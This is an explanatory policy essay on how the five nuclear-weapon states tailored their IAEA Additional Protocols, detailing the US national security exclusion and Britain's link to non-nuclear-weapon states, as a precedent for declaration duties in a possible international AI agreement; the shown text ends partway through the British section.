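# The Additional Protocols of the five nuclear-weapon states and unequal declaration duties in an AI agreement

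## Two classes of state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Model Additional Protocol

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into two classes. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons for now. All other parties, the non-nuclear-weapon states, have promised never to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material to verify this. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, that expands what a state reports and where inspectors may go. A non-nuclear-weapon state that concludes a protocol accepts the whole text. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states chose how much of it to accept, and all five have lighter obligations than the full text would impose.

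An international agreement on AI might copy that arrangement or reverse it. A few states hold most of the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and companies based in those states make the most capable models. Those states could insist on declaring less than other parties, as the nuclear-weapon states did. The other parties could answer that the states with the most AI resources should declare the most. Either side's use of the nuclear precedent depends on why governments accepted it, and the negotiating record covers their reasons in unusual detail.

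### The 1967 date and the duty to accept safeguards

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition depends on that past event, not on what weapons a state holds today, so no other state can now enter the class. A country that armed itself later can join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons. South Africa dismantled its arsenal and joined in July 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII cannot pass without the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

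The two classes also make different promises. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. In Article II, the other states agree not to make or acquire them. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and requires no inspections.

Safeguards (the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material and activities) follow from Article II. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept them on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, solely to verify that it meets its own obligations under the treaty. The state must start negotiating an agreement with the IAEA no later than the day it joins and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. Diplomats call this a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The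 standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is only for non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state never promised to keep its material out of bombs, so on this reasoning inspectors have no such promise to verify.

The five do have one duty related to safeguards. Like every other party, they may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under IAEA safeguards when it arrives. Together with Article I, this means the treaty regulates their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states but not their domestic programmes. Four of the five later based their protocols on this distinction.

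### Voluntary offer agreements

The reasoning from Article II leaves out the burdens of inspection. Besides detecting cheating, inspection costs the inspected party money, interrupts the running of its plants and reveals its industrial secrets to outsiders. During the negotiation of the NPT, the industrialised states without nuclear weapons feared that they would bear these burdens while their American or British competitors would not. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty, and by late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty's acceptance.

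President Johnson answered that the United States was asking no country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself, and he promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those of direct national security significance. This is how the American delegate recalled the promise thirty years later, in the Board minutes printed in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997).

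The promise became a new type of treaty, the voluntary offer agreement, and all five nuclear-weapon states have since concluded one. Each state tells the IAEA which facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA applies safeguards to nuclear material in the ones it selects. The American agreement's stated purpose, quoted in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), is to encourage wide adherence to the NPT by showing other states that they would not be "placed at a commercial disadvantage". *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, by Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives the same reason for voluntary offer agreements in general.

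These agreements were meant as a gesture of parity towards the five nuclear-weapon states' commercial rivals, not as a way to detect violations by the five. The parity is incomplete, because a plant in one of the five faces inspection only if its government lists it and the IAEA then selects it. In choosing, the IAEA considers whether a facility would give it useful practice with new methods or equipment. Uribe and colleagues reported in 2009 that the IAEA was safeguarding no facility in Russia.

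### From Iraq to the Model Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, had been running a clandestine weapons programme in undeclared facilities. A 2002 IAEA booklet on safeguards explains that inspectors' routine access had generally stopped at agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities, and that the system concentrated on what the state itself had reported. The system could establish that declared material was where it should be, but it was poorly equipped to find a second, undeclared programme. Concern grew in 1992 when, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2019), the IAEA discovered that North Korea had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor and hidden the work from inspectors.

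The IAEA's secretariat responded with a reform package named Programme 93+2, which immediately raised the question of whether the IAEA already had the legal power to ask states for more. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history written at Brookhaven National Laboratory from the meeting records, gives the fullest account of what followed. In 1995 the secretariat set out two readings of the IAEA's powers. Under the generous reading, which Spain leaned towards, the IAEA's duty to verify that a state has no undeclared material implies whatever powers that duty requires. Under the strict reading, which Egypt leaned towards, each power must be explicit. The secretariat pointed out that a safeguards agreement has two parties, so the IAEA could not reinterpret it alone. States could allow extra measures voluntarily,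 but they could also withdraw that permission, and the secretariat wanted something more stable. It therefore put into effect the measures that existing agreements already covered and proposed a new legal instrument for the rest.

Committee 24, which was open to all IAEA member states, drafted the Model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, with 61 states taking part. The Board of Governors approved it on 15 May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540, the number specialists still use to cite it.

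Article 2 contains the new declarations. The American government's commentary, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, says that the broad information they provide about a country's nuclear industry makes the early stages of a weapons programme harder to hide and gives the IAEA a baseline to compare with what it learns elsewhere.

| Article | What the state declares |
|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Government-backed fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and its location |
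| 2.a.(ii) | Operating details of facilities that the IAEA considers useful and the state agrees to give |
| 2.a.(iii) | Every building on each nuclear site, with its use, its contents and a site map |
| 2.a.(iv) | Scale of work wherever firms carry out fifteen listed activities, e.g. making centrifuge rotor tubes |
| 2.a.(v) | Uranium mines, and uranium and thorium concentration plants: location, status, capacity, output |
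| 2.a.(vi) | Larger stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel, and trade in them for non-nuclear use |
| 2.a.(vii) | Nuclear material exempt from safeguards: quantities, uses and locations |
| 2.a.(viii) | Whereabouts or reprocessing of certain wastes on which safeguards have ended |
| 2.a.(ix) | Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material; on request, confirmation of imports |
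| 2.a.(x) | General plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years |
| 2.b | Private research on sensitive processes, and activities near a site that the IAEA asks about |

Most of these declarations are due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year. States report exports under 2.a.(ix) every quarter, and the IAEA can match these reports against information from importers. If one state reports shipping a reactor vessel, for example, the IAEA may ask the buyer to confirm that it arrived. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), a sheet of corrections, specifies that the importer confirms what another state has reported about exports to it. An exporter's declaration can therefore expose an importer, which is the main practical reason to want declarations from a nuclear-weapon state that nobody suspects of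 cheating.

Article 2.b is less strict than the rest. It requires the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information, because several governments doubted that their constitutions let them compel private firms and laboratories that handle no nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues find the same phrase in the access articles, where it solves the same problem.

### Complementary access and managed access

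The protocol gives the IAEA a right to visit, because declarations are worth little if nobody may check them. These visits are called complementary access because they supplement routine inspections of nuclear material. Article 4 forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and what it may do on a visit depends on the place.

Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site, or at declared mines, concentration plants, stores and waste locations, on a selective basis to check that no undeclared material or activity is present. They need no prior suspicion. They may visit a declared research laboratory or component factory only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. They may also visit a decommissioned facility to confirm that it is out of use. The IAEA may name a location that the state has not declared, but inspectors must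 first take environmental samples there (air, water, soil, swabs from surfaces) and may look around further only if the samples do not resolve the question. Sampling across a whole region under Article 9 cannot begin until the Board approves the method.

Inspectors normally give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. The notice period falls to two hours, or less in exceptional cases, when they are already on a site and want to see another building there.

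Suppose a state declares a workshop that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges, and its figures conflict with the exports that other states have reported. The IAEA first asks the government to explain the discrepancy, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of a visit. If the answer does not satisfy the IAEA, inspectors can arrive the next day, inspect the workshop, take swabs, and read the relevant production and shipping records. If the state cannot provide access, for example because the owner has a legal right to refuse and does so, it must try without delay to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

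Managed access limits what inspectors see during a visit. Under Article 7, a state may ask for special arrangements to stop the spread of information that would help someone build a weapon, to meet safety or physical protection rules, or to protect commercial secrets. An operator might cover a control panel, for example, or fix the route that inspectors walk. The state can identify places where it may want such arrangements when it files its declaration. But the arrangements may not prevent the IAEA from carrying out the work needed to give credible assurance that there are no undeclared nuclear material or activities at the location, so a state cannot use managed access to refuse a visit. Military secrecy is not one of the three grounds, which is a problem for states that make nuclear weapons but not for those that have renounced them.

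### How the five came to choose their own terms

The secretariat's first three drafts of the protocol covered only states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Many of those states objected, as they had in the 1960s, to new burdens that the nuclear-weapon states would escape. Egypt wanted the preamble to call for universal and non-discriminatory application. Spain proposed that states without comprehensive agreements should select the provisions relevant to them. India, which was outside the NPT, held that the protocol could not apply to states without comprehensive agreements. In October 1996 the nuclear-weapon states sided with India in a dispute over the title, arguing that it should refer only to comprehensive agreements.

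At the same session, Belgium proposed a solution in a draft foreword, which said the nuclear-weapon states would "identify the measures they can apply" without undermining their duty under Article I not to help others get nuclear weapons. Brazil disliked letting them pick and choose, and China also opposed the idea. By January 1997 the five had consulted one another, and the United Kingdom proposed a replacement text that it described as the most they would accept. The American delegate warned that attempts to improve it would fail.

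Australia nevertheless proposed two additions. The first would have required each nuclear-weapon state to consult the IAEA before choosing its measures. The second added "efficiency" to non-proliferation as a purpose of those measures, to cover matters such as inspectors' visas and cost savings. China and Russia asked for the consultation clause to be removed. It was dropped in April, which disappointed Japan; the chairman thought the clause useful but not essential. The efficiency clause remained despite China's objections.

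The foreword therefore sets a different rule for each group. Protocols with states under comprehensive safeguards "shall contain all of the measures in this Model Protocol". For the nuclear-weapon states, the Board asked the IAEA's Director General to negotiate protocols containing those measures "that each nuclear-weapon State has identified as capable of contributing" to the aims of non-proliferation and efficiency, and as consistent with its duties under Article I. Each of the five states therefore decides for itself which measures meet these criteria. A further paragraph covers other states that are prepared to accept some measures.

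The majority agreed to this partly because the five had arguments for it. France observed that civil and military work overlap in some nuclear-weapon states and not in others, so uniform terms would not fit. Russia pointed to the cost of inspecting so many facilities. The stronger reason was probably a bargain over timing. Acceptance by countries such as Germany and Japan depended on what the nuclear-weapon states would do, and in January 1997 the committee's chairman told members that the commitments of the two classes would proceed with "a certain degree of parallelism". The Board would hear what each of the five offered before it voted.

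On 15 May, the five nuclear-weapon states told the Board what they would accept. The United States offered to accept every provision, with an exception for national security. The United Kingdom and France offered declarations and access tied to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, while Russia and China offered declarations without inspector access. The Board then approved the model text, and Rosenthal and colleagues judge that there would have been no consensus without these commitments. The minutes the IAEA printed show that some states were still dissatisfied. Belgium accepted that different nuclear histories might justify different commitments, but Switzerland regretted that four of the five had not matched the American offer and considered their position at odds with universality. Egypt welcomed the statements as steps in the right direction but did not want stronger safeguards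 to widen the gap between the two classes of state.

### Free to conclude, bound to perform

People often call the five protocols voluntary, and the word covers two different things.

Neither the NPT nor the model text obliges a nuclear-weapon state to conclude a protocol or sets a date for doing so. Rosenthal and colleagues find that the five accepted an obligation to move roughly in parallel with other states, but "obligation" seems a strong word for the chairman's statement of what he understood them to intend. Non-nuclear-weapon states are in a similar position. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an assistant director general of the IAEA, told the committee that the protocol's first article did not settle whether anyone had a legal duty to adhere, and the Brookhaven history finds at most an ambiguous hint of one in the foreword. The two classes differ over content, because only a nuclear-weapon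 state can edit the standard text instead of accepting or rejecting it as written.

That freedom ends once a protocol is in force. The state must then make the declarations listed in the protocol, on the dates it gives, and admit inspectors wherever it provides for access. ElBaradei added that the protocol and the underlying safeguards agreement must then be read as a single agreement. The decision to join is voluntary but the reports that follow are not, so Uribe and colleagues are only partly right to describe the information that nuclear-weapon states provide under their protocols as "entirely voluntary". In May 1997, the American delegate told the Board that the country's protocol and voluntary offer agreement would together legally bind it to make every report listed in Article 2. The American protocol, the last of the five, entered into force on 6 January 2009.

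## The United States: every declaration category, with a national security exclusion

The American protocol is the closest of the five to the model text. It contains every category of declaration in Article 2 and all the model's provisions on access, including visits to places the IAEA chooses. Uribe and colleagues compared the two texts and found that they differ only in Article 1, where the American negotiators added two paragraphs. Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, allows the United States to exclude some activities from the protocol altogether. Article 1.c allows it to restrict what inspectors see of those activities when it does let them in. The protocol is INFCIRC/288/Add.1, a March 2009 addendum to *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*, the IAEA circular containing the American voluntary offer agreement.

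### Who decides, and what the exclusion covers

Article 1.b commits the United States to apply the whole protocol except where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with those activities. The protocol's list of definitions does not include that phrase. On its face, the clause sets a factual test, since an outsider could in principle work out whether a visit to a given building would expose such an activity.

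The American government reads the clause differently. In 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell submitted the protocol to President Bush with an article-by-article analysis. According to the analysis, the clause applies where the United States *decides*, at its "sole discretion", that such access would result. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), which recommended ratification, gave senators the same reading. Uribe and colleagues point out that the United States also does not have to give its reasons to the IAEA or to other governments.

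The department whose secrets could be exposed decides whether to apply the national security exclusion. The Department of Defense's public procedures, *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), define the exclusion as a "unilateral right" of any lead agency with national security interests. The lead agencies are the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and State, the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear plants.

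The Pentagon interprets "direct national security significance" broadly, to cover any of its current or former activities connected with the military, national security or homeland defence. Its examples include training, supply and personnel as well as intelligence and research. An activity can qualify even if the information associated with it is unclassified. The department also excludes places it does not own if they are so close to a defence site, or so closely connected with one, that a visit could expose the site. It declares none of its own activities under the protocol. The exclusion does not apply to American government property abroad, where the department has to rely on its agreements with the host country.

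### From a company's report to the declaration

Suppose a company makes a listed centrifuge component in a building beside a workshop that does secret work for the Navy. The company reports its manufacturing to the Department of Commerce. According to the NRC, Commerce needs the forms by 31 January for the annual update. The Pentagon's nuclear treaty manager gets the data from Commerce and the other civilian agencies and sends it to the armed services and defence agencies, which have 60 days to review it.

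The reviewers must approve any entry that has no connection with a location or activity of direct security significance to the department. If the Navy judges that a visit to the company could expose the workshop, the company's entry comes out of the declaration. The entry also stays out while the Navy lacks the information to decide. The manager then sends the list of exclusions to Commerce. If another agency objects, a presidential directive of 2008 governs the dispute. Congress sees the draft after this review, and the IAEA receives the remaining entries.

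Suppose the Navy approves the entry and the company's building appears in the declaration. If the Navy's work changes the following year, the Pentagon can exclude the building for a fixed period or indefinitely, or have it removed from the declaration. If inspectors ask to visit before then, the U.S. Code requires government personnel to accompany them at all times, and the American team will try to arrange the visit so that the inspectors do not see the workshop. If that would not be enough, the Pentagon's members of the team ask for an exclusion. If the Americans disagree and the protocol's deadlines leave no time to settle the matter, they apply the exclusion by default.

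The United States can also exclude a technique instead of a place. The government told the Senate that it would not let inspectors take environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites, presumably because particles there could reveal details of the weapons work. Sampling across a whole region is even less likely, because the IAEA's Board would have to approve the method and the U.S. Code would require the President to report to Congress that the sampling would not give access to anything of direct national security significance.

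### Managed access as an alternative

Managed access lets a visit go ahead under restrictions, while the exclusion can prevent the visit. Article 1.c adds military secrecy to the model text's three grounds for managed access, and no non-nuclear-weapon state has that right.

| | Managed access, Article 7 | Managed access, Article 1.c | Exclusion, Article 1.b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any state with the full model text, and the United States | The United States | The United States |
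| What it protects | Information useful to bomb-makers, safety and physical protection, commercial secrets | Activities of direct national security significance, with associated places and information | The same as Article 1.c |
| Effect | Inspectors visit under restrictions | Inspectors visit under restrictions | The activity stays out of the declaration, or inspectors may not enter or may not use a certain technique |

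When they concluded the protocol, the United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of possible restrictions. American hosts may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and confine instruments and sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they may admit only individual inspectors to part of a location. The government expected to use these methods at installations that do both unclassified civil work and secret work.

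The Pentagon's policy is to use managed access as far as possible and to apply the exclusion only where managed access would fail. This preference has limited effect because much of the selection happens before anyone proposes a visit. The government declares only unclassified activities for which it expects to be able to give inspectors enough access, managed if necessary, to check the declaration. It therefore leaves activities that are too sensitive even for a managed visit off the list from which the IAEA chooses.

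### Undeclared material that the IAEA accepts

The government acknowledged in its 2002 analysis that, as a result, the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities outside both the protocol and the voluntary offer agreement, including certain activities at locations in its civil nuclear programme. The analysis adds, "The Agency knows and accepts that this will be the case." In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors look for undeclared material. The Foreign Relations Committee concluded that there is little for the IAEA to discover in the United States, because the country has the right to make nuclear weapons.

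The difference affects what the IAEA can conclude after its inspections. *Implementing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a United States paper for the other NPT parties, explains that a state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol before the IAEA will conclude that all of its nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. No nuclear-weapon state has a comprehensive agreement. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that monitors nuclear policy, the IAEA concludes only that the five states' material under safeguards in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow.

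### What the protocol is for

The protocol cannot show that the United States has no secret nuclear work, so Powell had to justify it by its use elsewhere. In his letter of 30 April 2002, he wrote that the United States would provide information and access to help the IAEA develop procedures, tools and techniques for detecting undeclared activities in non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, contrasts this purpose with that of the Model Additional Protocol, which is to enable the IAEA to detect undisclosed activities in the state that signs.

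The other aims Powell gave in his letter were diplomatic. Accepting the same text would continue the effort President Johnson began in 1967 to demonstrate commercial parity. It would also strengthen American efforts to promote the protocol abroad, and Powell credited the American signature with influencing many states' early decisions to accept it. He also wrote, "The Additional Protocol contains no arms control or disarmament undertakings." The protocol therefore adds nothing to the American duty under Article VI of the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament.

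These purposes also shape how the United States expects the IAEA to use its rights. The United States has told the IAEA that it expects requests for access to help improve safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states. It has also said that it foresees no need for inspectors to request a visit over a discrepancy before the United States has had a chance to explain it, although Article 4 permits this when delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. And it expects the IAEA to ask only whether the declarations about civil activities are complete, correct and consistent with one another. These expectations don't change the wording of the articles, but an IAEA that followed them would have a much narrower role in the United States than it has elsewhere under the same articles.

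The protocol still serves the commercial aim despite the exclusion. Most of the burden on industry is collecting information, filing reports and preparing for visits, and the NRC notes that the protocol extended reporting and access to more American facilities and companies than the earlier agreement had. The parity is still imperfect, because an American manufacturer can avoid inspection if its neighbour works for the armed forces, while a German one cannot.

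### Ten and a half years between signature and entry into force

The United States signed the protocol on 12 June 1998, a day after the IAEA's Board approved it. The protocol could take effect only once the United States notified the IAEA that it had met its own legal requirements, so the United States controlled the timing. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the chronology. President Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in May 2002, almost four years after the signing, and the Senate consented on 31 March 2004. Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and in February 2008 Bush signed the order authorising agencies to collect the information. The protocol entered into force in January 2009.

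The Senate attached two conditions and eight understandings. The first condition required the President to certify, before ratifying, that within 180 days of ratification the government would have regulations in force for the exclusion, manage access according to agreed guidance, and have completed security and counterintelligence training at sensitive declared locations. The second required a similar certification that the government would finish assessing what inspectors might learn at sensitive sites. The understandings dealt mainly with reports to Congress and the protection of information. The senators therefore did not change the list of declarations and focused on whether the government was ready to protect secrets when the IAEA used its new rights.

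To prepare for the protocol, the government had to draft legislation and regulations, prepare defence sites, and contact companies and institutions that might have to report or receive inspectors. Uribe and colleagues suggest that the time needed to prepare the Department of Energy's national laboratories may explain the delay. Joe and Hoiland (2009), in *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force*, describe years of training, tabletop exercises, draft declarations and a mock visit at one of these laboratories. But laboratory preparation is probably only part of the explanation, because the protocol took almost four years to reach the Senate, and Congress took more than two and a half years after the Senate's consent to pass the implementing law.

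The exclusion probably added to the delay. A state with no nuclear weapons programme can prepare a site by listing what is there. The United States also had to establish which activities at each site were civil, which were military, and what an inspector might learn about the military activities while inspecting the civil ones.

### Declarations and visits since 2009

The first American declaration was substantial, with a draft of 266 pages. The Government Printing Office accidentally posted the draft online on 7 May 2009, two days after Congress received it, because House officials had not recognised "Sensitive but Unclassified" as a restriction on publication. The United States sent the final version to the IAEA on 3 July, just inside the 180-day limit.

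GAO's description of the draft shows that the agencies included some institutions connected with nuclear weapons. The document covered activities at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the weapons, and identified the building and vault that held highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Officials from the Departments of Energy and Commerce and the NRC told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security, and most of the nuclear information was already public. IPFM's *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) treats the episode as evidence that states could be much more open. IPFM, an international group of experts on fissile materials, called on the other nuclear-weapon states, and on non-nuclear-weapon states, to let the IAEA publish their lists.

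For later years there are official totals but no published lists. The United States reported in April 2013 that it had declared more than 330 activities to the IAEA the previous year, including fuel-cycle research, uranium mining and concentration, and the manufacture of listed equipment. It was also reporting exports every quarter. In the same report, it said that in 2010 it had hosted the first complementary access visits in any nuclear-weapon state, but it did not say how many there were. These figures are more than thirteen years old, so they indicate the scale of the declarations but are not a current count.

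Inspections under the older voluntary offer agreement suggest that the IAEA makes little use of wide access to a state where it has little to find. By 2013, the United States had made almost 300 facilities eligible for safeguards, and the IAEA had carried out almost 800 inspections since 1980. Yet the Foreign Relations Committee learned in 2004 that every inspection since 1993 had been at the American government's request, to safeguard material it no longer needed for defence. Uribe and colleagues counted two facilities under safeguards in 2009, and Hiroshima for Peace more recently listed one, a storage facility. The IAEA has limited money and staff, so it has good reason to use them where an inspection could uncover a violation. Complementary access in the United States is probably rare for the same reason, whatever the exclusion permits.

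### Almost the full text, with a scope that one party decides

The American protocol has by far the broadest wording of the five, but the wording does not show how much the United States declares. Uribe and colleagues observe that the national security exclusion in Article 1.b could in theory confine the protocol to a few isolated programmes that are easy to visit, or block complementary access entirely. A declaration of 300 entries and one of 30 could both be consistent with the article as the government reads it.

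The procedures also make officials more likely to exclude too much than too little. An official who declares a building that should have stayed secret may be responsible for a security breach, while one who excludes a building unnecessarily will probably hear no complaint, because the IAEA does not know what is missing. The Pentagon's rules add to this bias, since missing information and lack of time both lead to exclusion. So does Congress's 2006 law, which bars all classified information from the declaration, although Article 1.b refers only to matters of direct national security significance. The government also told the IAEA in advance that it would make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and of managed access.

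Some restraints limit the use of the exclusion. The armed services must let through entries that do not affect them, officials may have to justify an exclusion to their superiors, and other agencies can object. A nearly empty declaration would also embarrass a government that was urging other countries to accept the full text of the protocol. The 2009 draft is good evidence that these restraints had some effect. It is weaker evidence about the exclusion as a whole, because neither its 266 pages nor the later total of 330 activities shows how many entries the agencies removed.

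How much the exclusion matters depends on the protocol's purpose. The IAEA can practise its methods at declared American sites without knowing about the others, and American companies can bear a burden similar to their competitors' even if defence contractors are exempt. For these purposes, letting the United States judge for itself what to exclude is a reasonable concession in return for the rest of the text. The same exclusion would defeat an agreement meant to limit what the United States itself does, because the activities most likely to break the limit would also be the easiest to exclude.

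Outside review of each exclusion would solve the problem, but the United States would have to show the reviewers its secrets. As a smaller reform, it could tell the IAEA each year how many entries its agencies had withheld and under which article. The IAEA still couldn't tell whether a particular exclusion was justified, but it would notice if the declaration began to shrink.

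## The United Kingdom and France: declarations tied to non-nuclear-weapon states

The United States accepted every category of declaration but kept the right to remove sensitive entries. Britain and France instead protected their weapons programmes by narrowing the categories themselves, so that most activities count only if they involve a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under this link condition, a British laboratory that works only for British customers has nothing to declare under most headings, whether or not its work is secret, and no official has to decide whether declaring it would threaten national security.

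The condition follows from what the two governments wanted the protocol to do. Uribe and colleagues describe both texts as adapted to one goal, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to states that have none. Del Picchia (2013), the French Senate's rapporteur on the protocol, gives the same aim in *Rapport sur le projet de loi portant application du protocole additionnel* and adds that searching for undeclared activities would make no sense in a state with nuclear weapons. On this view, the IAEA needs the United Kingdom and France mainly for information about other countries.

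### What Britain declares

The British protocol now in force is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018). Article 2 has nine categories of declaration and a separate paragraph on private research. The wording that ties declarations to non-nuclear-weapon states varies between them.

The required link to a non-nuclear-weapon state is loosest for research. Britain declares fuel-cycle research that the government funds, authorises or controls if the researchers do the work for or with such a state, or if the work is "otherwise relevant to" one. "Relevant to" could cover a project with no foreign participants, such as a British study of a type of fuel that only another country uses. The link is similar for private research on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes, but Britain promises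 only to make every reasonable effort to obtain the information.

The British research category is wider than the model's in one respect, since it includes work with nuclear material. The model can leave that work out because inspectors already follow all the nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain has material outside safeguards, which is presumably why its text goes further.

For manufacturing, Britain describes the scale of work at each place that carries out one of the fifteen listed activities, but only where the work involves "links with fuel cycle operations" in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain also declares mines and concentration plants that produce for such a state, but reports only the output intended for that state. It declares material exempt from safeguards if someone processes or uses it for such a state.

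The trade categories depend on where goods come from or go to:

- Britain reports exports of listed equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states, and at the IAEA's request it confirms what they have reported about their exports to Britain.
- It reports certain radioactive wastes that have come from a non-nuclear-weapon state or will go to one.
- It reports trade with these states in uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel, above ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium in a year. The model covers this trade only when the material is for non-nuclear use, while the British text covers it whatever the use.

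Two categories of information do not require a link to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain may agree to supply operating details about facilities that the IAEA has selected for safeguards. It must also declare its general plans for the civil fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the British authorities have approved them. Britain would therefore have to declare an approved plan for a new enrichment plant even if the plant would never serve a foreign customer. The British text adds the word "civil" to the model's wording, which excludes military plans. Uribe and colleagues overlook the ten-year plans when they write that Britain limits Article 2 to activities for or with non-nuclear-weapon states.

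They correctly identify two omissions from the model: the description of every building on each nuclear site, and activities near a site that the IAEA asks about. They miss a third, the domestic stocks of impure uranium and thorium. Britain declares only the part of these stocks that it trades.

The missing site descriptions are the largest loss of information. The European Commission's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) obliges thirteen non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Union, including Germany, to give the IAEA a map of each site and a description of each building's use. An inspector can then notice a new building and ask what it is for. Inspectors in Britain have no such baseline, but this matters less because a secret military building on a British site would not in itself break the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

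### One factory with two customers

Suppose a factory in England makes rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. In 2026 it sells all of them to an enrichment plant in Britain that has no foreign customers. Making rotor tubes is one of the fifteen listed activities, but the work has no link with a non-nuclear-weapon state, so Britain doesn't declare the factory.

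In February 2027 the factory ships its first tubes to an enrichment plant in Japan. The machines, staff and product are the same as before, but Britain must now send the IAEA two reports. By 30 May, sixty days after the end of the quarter, it must report what the goods are, how many were shipped, when they left and where in Japan the customer will use them. By 15 May 2028 it must describe the scale of the factory's operations during 2027. The factory also becomes a declared location, which inspectors may ask to visit if its figures conflict with other information. If the Japanese contract ends and the factory goes back to supplying only the British plant, Britain leaves it out of later declarations.

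A factory in Germany would appear in the German declaration in every one of these years, whoever bought the tubes.

Subcontracting makes the condition harder to apply. If the factory sells its tubes to another British company, which assembles centrifuges for Japan, the tubes still end up in a Japanese plant. The phrase "links with fuel cycle operations" seems broad enough to cover the tube maker, but the government would first have to find out where the tubes were going, and the tube maker might not know.

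The link condition works best for open sales, because the IAEA can compare Britain's report of the shipment with Japan's declaration. It is much less useful against a secret sale to a foreign weapons programme, which neither the seller nor the buyer would report. Inspectors would at least know that a German factory existed and roughly how much it made, and they could ask why its output exceeded its known orders. For a British factory that officially has only domestic customers, the IAEA would have to rely on the British government to discover the sale. Britain has its own reasons to stop such a sale, including its duty under Article I of the treaty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

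### What inspectors may visit in Britain

Britain kept complementary access, so inspectors may go to any place in a facility that the IAEA has selected for safeguards, and to declared mines, material and waste locations. They may also visit the research laboratories, factories and importers that Britain declares, but if Britain cannot provide access to one of these, it may satisfy the IAEA by other means. As in the model protocol, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less at a site they are already inspecting.

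Britain's protocol permits visits for fewer reasons than the Model Additional Protocol does, and it does not allow a general search for secret British activities. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors may visit a nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there. In Britain, they may visit only to settle a question about the declaration, to resolve an inconsistency, to confirm that a facility they once safeguarded is out of use, or to make safeguards at the selected facilities more effective or efficient.

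The IAEA may also name a location that Britain has not declared and take environmental samples there, but only if this helps it detect undeclared material or activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Suppose inspectors find particles of enriched uranium in another country, and its government says they arrived on second-hand British equipment. Samples from the British plant the equipment came from could support or contradict that explanation. If the samples didn't settle the question, inspectors could look around the plant and measure radiation. The IAEA could not ask for the same samples just to learn whether Britain was secretly enriching uranium. A similar condition applies to sampling across a whole region.

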